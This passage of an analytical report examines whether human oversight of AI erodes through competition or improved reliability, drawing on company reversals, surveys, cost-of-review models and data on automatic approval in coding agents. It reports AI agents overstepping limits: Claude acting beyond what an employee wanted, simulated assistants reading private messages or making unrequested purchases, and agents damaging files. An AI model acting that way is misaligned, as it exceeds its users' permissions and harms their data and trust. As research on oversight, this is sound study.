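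McDonald's began testing AI order-taking with IBM in 2021, according to McGraw Hill's *Keeping Up with the Competition* (2024), and ended the test in July 2024. KSL's *A major change is coming to Taco Bell drive-throughs* describes customers' complaints about wrong orders, including one for nine sweet teas that the customer didn't want. The test covered just over 100 restaurants. People were still taking orders at thousands of others, so McDonald's had kept the training and routines it needed to return to human order-taking. However, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants' future".

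### A pause at Taco Bell

By August 2025, AI was taking orders at about 500 Taco Bell drive-throughs. Customers complained, and pranksters placed huge orders, including one for 18,000 cups of water. Restaurant Dive reports that the chain's parent company, Yum, slowed the rollout to rethink it. Taco Bell planned to keep the AI but have people check it more. It said it would coach restaurants on when to use the AI and when to "really monitor voice AI and jump in as necessary", as quoted in Briefly's *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through*.

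The slowdown lasted less than a year. On 30 June 2026, Yum announced a deal to keep adding voice AI, which by then was running at more than 890 US restaurants, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*.

It is unclear how much monitoring continued after the expansion. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* cites a 2025 study in which mystery shoppers made 120 visits to Taco Bell, Wendy's and Bojangles restaurants using voice AI. Employees stepped in on 22% of the visits. Staff could therefore still take over an order partway through, but this figure does not measure how often anyone was listening when nothing went wrong.

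### Klarna hired people and automated more

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most often cited case. Its AI assistant handled about two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, and the company said the assistant did the work of 700 agents. According to Gizmodo, Klarna's total headcount had fallen from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to "natural attrition" rather than layoffs.

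In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a group of remote agents who log in when they want to work. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new agents would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already paid through contractors. Some of the new jobs would therefore have replaced existing human jobs rather than the AI.

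Klarna restored the option of talking to a person, but the AI's share of the work probably grew. The company said the pilot was "not a step back from automation" (quoted by Mousico in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*), and its later figures support this. By early 2026, the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents (Sacra, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*). In November, a spokesperson told Hong that Klarna had directly hired a "small number" of skilled people and needed human agents for complex, sensitive cases (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*).

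### Ford brought back the checking

Ford's case is closer to oversight because Ford had automated the work of checking, although its AI inspected cars and designs rather than another AI's work. According to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*, the company's automated systems and 900 AI cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. In June 2026, Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, admitted that the company had mistakenly thought giving an AI the design requirements would be enough to get good results. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* adds that Ford had failed to preserve its veterans' knowledge before many of them left.

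Over three years, Ford assembled about 350 veteran engineers. Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver* reports that they included former employees and people who had moved to suppliers. Bussewitz's (2026) *What to consider if a company … wants you back* reports that Ford described them as "hired or promoted". Some had therefore never left, although many headlines say that Ford rehired all 350. The veteran engineers now lead mandatory quality reviews, train younger engineers and help reprogram the AI, which Ford still uses.

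Restoring human checks seems to have benefited Ford. In 2026, the company topped J.D. Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years (The Next Web, *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings on warranty and recalls at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars (SmarterArticles, *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You*, 2026). Even at $250,000 each, 350 engineers would cost less than $90 million a year. Ford credits the AI with some of the improvement, so the engineers' contribution is unknown.

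Ford's case shows that a company can restore checking after losing much of its expertise. But Ford had two advantages that many companies overseeing AI agents will lack. It pays for most of its own missed defects through warranties and recalls, so it had a strong financial reason to act. It could also hire experienced engineers who had stayed employed at suppliers. It is hard to tell whether three years was slow. Ford may have struggled to find people or realised only gradually how many it needed.

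### How often companies reverse automation

Nobody keeps a public count of reversals. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that sells employment tests, told Bussewitz that firms whose shareholders liked the original cuts may prefer to undo them quietly. Most of the figures come from companies that sell to employers. *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026) draws on a survey by Robert Half, a staffing firm. *AI-led layoffs* (2026) comes from Careerminds, which provides career help for dismissed workers, and *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) comes from Orgvue, which makes workforce planning software. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* also promotes the company's software, but it uses employers' personnel records rather than opinions.

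| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June and July 2026 | 16% (19.1% in the US) said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back |
| Robert Half | More than 2,000 US hiring managers, April 2026 | 32% of those whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles |
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | After AI-led layoffs, 36% refilled more than half of the roles, and 33% refilled a quarter to a half |
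| Orgvue | 1,163 senior business leaders, February and March 2025 | 39% had cut staff because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies | 5.3% of people laid off for any reason returned to the same employer |

SHL's figure is very hard to believe. The US has roughly 160 million workers, so 19.1% would mean that about 30 million had lost a job to AI and then been invited back. Hong cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for about 176,000 announced job cuts from January 2025 through October 2026. Announcements miss many cuts, but not enough to explain the gap. In early 2026, Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main cause. Some of SHL's respondents may have counted losing a few tasks as being replaced.

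Robert Half's 32%, which Hong reports, is more plausible but gives little indication of how many jobs came back, because a company that cut 50 jobs and restored one counts as much as a company that restored all 50. It is also unclear which employers the 32% is a share of, because Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* describes three in ten of all employers as having cut and restored roles. Visier's measure is better because it counts people, but it misses jobs that a company refilled with someone new, and most of the layoffs in its records probably had nothing to do with AI. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier's rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise that Visier couldn't explain.

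Only a few of the survey answers concern checking the AI's work. Among the managers in Robert Half's survey whose organisations had reinstated roles, 38% said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. They represent about 12% of the organisations that had cut jobs because of AI. In the same group, 39% cited rising demand, which can bring jobs back even when the AI works well. In Careerminds' survey, 55% said the technology needed more human oversight than they had anticipated, though a company can find this out and still not provide the oversight.

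Two widely quoted figures on rehiring are forecasts. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that half of the layoffs attributed to AI will be quietly reversed, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower pay. Forrester's claim is much stronger. If every company cut the same number of jobs and half of the companies each refilled a tenth of theirs, Gartner's forecast would be correct, but only 5% of the layoffs would have been reversed.

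### Call centre jobs are still disappearing

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both reversed cuts in customer service, but employment in the field has kept falling. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the past eight quarters, most steeply in the latest one. In the US, the number of customer service representatives fell about 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

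These are net figures, so they already include rehired workers. Reversals have been too few to offset the cuts, despite the regret reported in surveys. The reversals may also be moving jobs abroad. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the Philippine call centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. This growth doesn't contradict Revelio Labs' finding, because most of that period came before the global peak.

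The decline could mean that companies are stuck with worse service, or that chatbots now handle many calls well enough. Employment figures alone are not enough to tell which.

### Why quick reversals say little about late ones

Visier found that laid-off people who returned did so after just under six months on average, and most returned within ten months. Only 2.1% of the organisations in Careerminds' survey took more than a year to rehire. But Careerminds surveyed people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so it could have found few, if any, slower reversals.

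Even without this flaw, a ratchet could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 companies cut staff and all discover that this was a mistake, at times spread evenly over the next three years. Suppose also that they can afford to reverse the cuts only in the first eight months, as in the earlier example of a review team whose skills fade. About 22 companies then reverse their cuts, after four months on average. The other 78 also regret their cuts but can't afford to reverse them. Someone who studied only the reversals would conclude that automation is easy to undo.

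Quick reversals would also be common if companies discovered most mistakes early. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know when each company discovered its problem, including the companies that did nothing about it. Those companies rarely make the news, because a firm whose losses fall between the triggers for removing and restoring review has no decision to announce.

The cases show that some cuts are easy to reverse while the staff and their skills are still available. This may be especially true in customer service. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual turnover at US call centres at 30% to 45%, so these businesses constantly recruit and train newcomers anyway. A company that needs reviewers with five years of training can't rebuild its team that way. After a long gap, its success in rebuilding would depend more on how quickly people relearn the skill than on how many once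 had it.

Former employees may also want better terms. In SHL's survey, 51% of those whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 8% would not return at all. In Visier's records, returning employees received a 5% pay rise, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. Forrester expects many companies to avoid such demands by hiring cheaper workers elsewhere, but those workers might lack the former employees' knowledge.

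Bringing back people to do a job is different from bringing back people to check the AI's work. A Klarna agent who handles a difficult complaint isn't reviewing what the assistant told other customers. The company could hire hundreds of such agents while its oversight level h stayed near zero for the chats the AI handles alone. Poor service also leads to complaints that push a company to respond, but customers may not notice that a company has stopped reviewing its AI's work until a serious error gets through.

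### What data would measure stickiness

Measuring stickiness would require three figures for each company: how long it took to restore oversight, what level it reached and how much that cost. The time should be counted from the decision to restore oversight, since a company that is satisfied without reviewers for two years and then rebuilds its team in a month isn't stuck. The sample should include every company that cut oversight, not just those that reversed the cut.

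The level of oversight should reflect how effectively people check the AI's work, because headcount alone would make a new team look as good as the one it replaced. Review logs would show how much of the work people examine, and deliberately planted errors would show how many mistakes they catch. Ford has published the size of its new team, but not how many veteran engineers it had lost or what replacing them cost.

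The cost of reversing automation should include recruitment, training, higher wages and delays, compared with what the company would have spent if it had kept its reviewers. Careerminds asked HR staff about something similar and found that 31% of organisations had spent more on bringing roles back than they had saved by cutting them, 42% had broken even and 27% had saved more than they spent. These figures are the staff's own estimates, and they leave out organisations that found rehiring too expensive to attempt.

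A new rule requiring human review from a fixed date would be a good test of whether lost capacity makes cuts to review hard to reverse, because companies that had cut review at different times would all have to restore it at once. If those that had cut it three years earlier rebuilt it as quickly, fully and cheaply as those that had cut it six months earlier, the ratchet effect of lost capacity would be weak. If they took far longer or never reached their old level, the easy reversals of 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to reversing cuts after a long period without review.

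## Telling competitive decline from decline because AI became more reliable

A company that never brings back human review may be unable to, or may no longer need it. Its review logs look the same either way. To tell which is true, we need to know what the company would have done without rivals, and whether human review would still be worth its cost today.

### When review pays without rivals

Suppose a company has no competitors and a person checks each piece of its AI's work before it takes effect. Let p be the share of pieces with a serious error, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, H the harm from an error that gets through, and R the cost of one review. Review pays when

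p × c × H > R.

If a review costs $2, an error does $1,000 of harm, and reviewers catch half of the errors, review saves more than it costs as long as more than 0.4% of pieces contain an error. If the AI improves until its error rate is below 0.4%, the company should drop review even without pressure from rivals, so the decline is driven by reliability rather than competition.

Rivals raise the threshold by making delay expensive. If waiting for review also loses the company $3 of business per piece, each review effectively costs $5 and the threshold rises to 1%. A company with an error rate of 0.7% then drops review that it would have kept without rivals.

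The two causes can also combine. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 0.7% while competition raises the threshold from 0.4% to 1%. The company drops review, which it would have kept if only one of these changes had happened. We can't sensibly say what share of such a decline each change caused.

The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, the threshold without rivals rises from 0.4% to about 1.5%. With an error rate of 1%, reviewers who catch half of the errors prevent $5 of harm for every $2 they cost, while reviewers who catch 13.6% prevent only $1.36. Neglecting review can therefore lower the catch rate enough that removing review looks justified.

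In that example, dropping the neglected review saves the company $0.64 per piece, but restoring the catch rate to 50% would gain it $3.64 per piece. Repairing review is therefore better if it adds less than $3 per piece to the cost of review. If the company had let review deteriorate to keep up with a rival, its later decision to scrap review would still result partly from competition, even though a company without rivals might do the same with reviewers that poor.

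A company without rivals is a useful benchmark for measuring the effect of competition, but it doesn't show how much oversight is enough. If each error also does $4,000 of harm to outsiders, review is worth its cost to society whenever the error rate is above 0.08%. A company that pays only for its own losses will stop reviewing once the rate falls to 0.4%, so oversight can decline too early even when the only cause is more reliable AI.

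### Why oversight may never return

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to the person or AI with the lowest risk-adjusted cost, which is the direct cost plus an allowance for errors and, for AI, for legal trouble and reputational damage. The model is about doing tasks, but it also applies to oversight if we treat checking as the task.

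Suppose a human check costs a company $5, including risk. An automated check costs $7, mostly because of the errors it might miss, and gets $0.50 cheaper each year. After four years the two cost the same, and from then on the company uses the automated check. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the company never goes back to people if AI costs never rise, human costs stay fixed and switching costs are negligible. They call this the irreversibility of automation, but it is not a ratchet, because the choice depends only on present costs. If the automated check became expensive or risky again, the company would immediately return to people.

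Temporary competition can make this kind of decline look like a ratchet. Suppose a race adds $1 of delay costs to each human check, so the company switches to automated checks after two years instead of four. If the race ends in year three, an automated check still costs $5.50, more than a human check, and a company that can switch freely goes back to people for another year. If the race ends in year five, an automated check costs $4.50, less than a human check, and the company keeps it. Oversight then stays low after the competitive pressure ends, as it would with a ratchet, but the company would have switched by then even without the race.

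A failure to restore human review is evidence of a ratchet only if the review would be worth having again. The Kennedy Space Center is therefore a more informative case than a long list of companies that never rehired their reviewers, because its staff wanted an extra engine review but managers lacked the people for it.

People can also become less useful as checkers while the AI improves. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, studied people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a reviewer thinks a code change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then sees a test result that makes it 75% likely to be safe. An AI that has seen the same result also reports 75%. A reviewer who counts this as separate evidence concludes that the change is 90% likely to be safe, even though the AI's report adds no new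 information.

In the model, the effect of this mistake depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, an assisted person does better than the person or the AI alone until the AI becomes very capable. AI advice makes the person perform worse when the overlap is large, so as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from a person alone to an AI alone. Amin and colleagues find that automation eventually becomes the best arrangement in every case if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. Training people to use AI's advice well would postpone that point.

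Both results depend on the AI's reliability improving steadily. A company's AI can also become less reliable, for example when the company gives it unfamiliar work or attackers start to target it. Such a setback is a good time to test for a ratchet because it makes human review more valuable again.

### What each explanation predicts

Five observations can help separate the two causes of a decline:

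| What to observe | If AI became more reliable | If competition drove the decline |
|---|---|---|
| A rival cuts oversight | No response | A similar cut follows |
| A more reliable model comes out | Oversight falls soon afterwards, mainly on tasks the model does better | Little change unless rivals move |
| The AI becomes less reliable | Oversight rises | Oversight rises later or not at all |
| A rule makes every company review more | Profits fall | Profits may rise |
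| The company drops review | Any rise in harm is smaller than the saving | Harm may rise by more than the cost of review itself |

The prediction about profits follows from the two-company game. If a rule raises both companies' oversight from zero to ½, each company's payoff rises from 0 to ⅜, because each benefits from the other's caution. A company that gains nothing from its rival's caution would lose ⅛ under the same rule. So companies that want a binding rule may be caught in a race, though a market leader may also want one because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

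Whether companies do more than the rule requires is less informative. Banerjee and colleagues show that an organisation required to give people a minimum share of a task will give them exactly that minimum if AI is always cheaper. Companies in a race would probably do the same.

The test based on harm needs care, because harm can rise even when dropping review is justified. With the original numbers and an error rate of 0.39%, removing review doubles the expected harm per piece from $1.95 to $3.90. Dropping review still benefits the company, because the extra $1.95 of harm is less than the $2 it saves. At an error rate of 0.7%, the extra harm is $3.50, so a company would drop review only if something else, such as the cost of delay, made up the $1.50 difference.

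A ratchet can follow either kind of decline, and a temporary rule requiring review would help detect it. In the earlier example of a disbanded review team, only the cost of rebuilding kept the company from resuming review. If a rule forced the company to rebuild the team, it would find the reviewers worth keeping after the rule expired. A company that had dropped review because its AI no longer needed checking would drop it again when the rule ended.

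A company's response to its rivals is the hardest of these observations to interpret, because competitors often get better AI at the same time and learn from each other. In the laboratory race, players could learn nothing about the risk from a rival's unsafe move, but they still reacted to it. But a company that sees a rival remove approval prompts may reasonably conclude that the prompts weren't working.

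The coding agents Claude Code, Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor all now offer a mode in which an automated check decides which actions can go ahead. Gomes and McPeak, announcing Cursor's version, explain that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them, which is also one of Anthropic's reasons. The companies may have copied each other, or each may have found the same solution to the same problem. A company's response to a rival's price cut would be better evidence of the effect of competition, because a price cut adds competitive pressure without providing evidence about how well prompts work.

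### How oversight changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

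Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a higher share of interrupted turns need not mean closer attention, because experienced users' turns may contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction set off about five actions for novices and 12 for experts. Expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but if new and experienced users differed by as much, interruptions per action would be 1% for new users and 0.75% for experienced ones.

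Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The increase in automatic approval isn't clear evidence for either cause. Users may have learned that the agent is reliable, grown tired of prompts, or felt pressure to work faster. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits.

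Turn length is a rough test of how users respond to new models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious work. Turn length then declined somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

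*AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside analysis by Jellyfish Research, found a clearer response to a new model. Using data from the software vendor's own customers, it reports that the longest turns held steady at 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, then rose above 150 minutes with its successor, Opus 4.7, before settling near 90. The new model therefore changed behaviour, but perhaps only while people were trying it out. The analysis also found low supervision in 83% of the longest turns, but this is partly true by definition, since a turn ends when the user steps in.

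The best support for the reliability explanation comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Pressure to move faster could explain the fall in interventions, but would not by itself double the success rate. However, Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they had succeeded.

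Among users generally, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Part of the drop came from people using it more for other work. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions, and running software from 14% to 21%. Fixing code still fell from about 43% to 32% of the remaining sessions. This is consistent with the AI making fewer mistakes, though some of the bugs would have been in code that people wrote.

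### The case for automatic approval

In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default in Claude Code. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode. However, sessions configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By the time of the change, they approved 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. That rate is roughly the share of proposed actions that are bad multiplied by the share of those that users catch, so the drop could mean that the AI was proposing fewer bad actions or that users were catching fewer of them.

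Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command. Even early in a session, testers caught only about 17% of these commands. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped six that the check allowed. Adding the testers' reviews to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $1,000, the added reviews would pay for themselves only if at least about 35% of all commands were dangerous.

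Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Anthropic used a model to rate how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval.

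By these measures, the change looks like a reliability-driven decline, because an automated check did better than the human approval it replaced. A company without rivals could have made the same decision. But there are several reasons for caution:

- Anthropic sells Claude Code, and automatic approval lets customers use it for longer at a stretch. The company designed the comparison and chose which results to publish.
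- The testers had nothing of their own to lose by approving a dangerous command.
- The real sessions came only from accounts that shared their data, and only from those the safety system had flagged. If that system also flags dangerous actions that the automated check has already blocked, it adds harmless sessions to the automatic group. Suppose serious harm was equally common in both modes, but the system flagged sessions with automatic approval 2.6 times as often. The result would still be 6.3% against 2.4%.
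- People chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The automated check may also be weaker on real mistakes than on the test commands. In the earlier account, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic then called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It has since improved the check, but the August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

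The value-of-review formula supports this distinction. Suppose 1% of actions contain a serious error and the automated check catches 89% of those errors, leaving errors in 0.11% of actions. If a careful person catches half of the remaining errors, each $2 review prevents an average of only $0.55 of harm when an error costs $1,000, but $550 when it costs $1 million.

Claude Code also stops approving actions automatically and goes back to prompting the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This matches the benchmark's response to falling reliability, but it restores only the prompts, and a user who has not read one for months may not catch much. The switch also happens only if the automated check detects the problem.

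### How much better human review could be

Anthropic compared its automated check with how people actually used permission prompts, not with the best human review it could design. An independent experiment suggests that these two kinds of human review could differ greatly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the task required.

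People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's test. However, Yan described every action in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which probably made people look harder. Some of the overreach was a matter of taste rather than danger, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants allowed.

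If a review costs $2 and an error costs $1,000, review that catches 59.6% of errors is worthwhile when the AI's error rate is above about 0.3%. Anthropic's testers caught 5% late in a session, and at that catch rate the threshold rises to 4%. The design of review can therefore affect the decision whether to review as much as a large improvement in the AI.

Giving people more control does not always make a design better. In a second version of the experiment, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants approved 46% of the overreach. In a third version, participants wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This version blocked only about 40%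 of overreach, though Yan added some of its participants after the initial random assignment.

Asking users to approve larger decisions may work better than asking about individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejection shows that the user read the plan, though it may only express a preference. A fair test of automatic approval would compare it with human review of plans and a few consequential actions, with the same errors planted in both groups.

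### Do people check more when more is at stake?

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found little sign that they look harder at work where an error could do more damage. They would do so if they chose their level of oversight by weighing the risks against the time and effort of review. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type without looking closely.

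Differences between developers also accounted for far more of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents (27.6%) than differences between activities did (2.1%), though most of the variation came from neither. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not, so knowing about the risks was not associated with more care.

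Developers reported these habits themselves. Some may skip close review because they have limited what the agent can access, and quickly approving a familiar action can be reasonable. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people relax oversight only where the AI has proved reliable.

Anthropic found a similar pattern with complex tasks. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes this to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. In the formula, the burden of review has risen, which can justify less of it even if the AI is no more reliable.

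For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on trust and the consequences of an action, as the benchmark predicts, but also on time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as a lasting preference.

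Reports of damage suggest that weak approval contributes to harm, but they don't show whether the problem is getting worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the action clear. These figures can't be turned into rates of damage because the total number of sessions is unknown. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so many reports would involve automatic approval even if it added no risk.

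Competition most likely affects individual reviewers through time pressure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand. The correlation is only about 0.2, and the pressure may come from colleagues rather than rival companies.

Comparing organisations with and without close rivals would test the effect of competition more directly. Researchers could follow public agencies and software companies that use the same agent for similar work. If human review fell by 20 percentage points in both groups after a new model came out, the decline could be explained without competition. If it fell by 20 points in the agencies and 35 in the companies, competition could account for up to 15 points of the companies' decline. The agencies would need stable budgets, because financial pressure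 can also reduce oversight, as it did when NASA cut its inspections despite having no commercial rival. AI suppliers could provide much of the data. Anthropic, for example, already records how its users set their approvals.
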